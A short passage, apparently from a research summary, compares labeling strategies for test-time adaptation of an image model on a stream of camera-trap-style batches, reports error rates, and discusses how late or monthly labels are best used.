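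With the smaller number of labels, most of the gain came from having labels at all. In a separate comparison with one batch in five labeled, labeling evenly spaced batches gave errors of 55.0 and 60.8 percent on the two tests, and labeling the batches the method chose gave 53.4 and 58.7 percent. The method used more of its labels early in the stream, when the model had adapted least. Skipping training on the unlabeled batches raised the method's average error by only 0.1 points, so a system with little time or power could skip it.

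The labels it chooses cannot replace the random sample, because they come from unusual images in unusually confident batches. Huzaifa and colleagues also found that methods of this kind deteriorate sharply when labels come late, so an ecologist who labels pictures once a month should use those labels to check the error rate and retrain the source model, rather than to guide adaptation from batch to batch.
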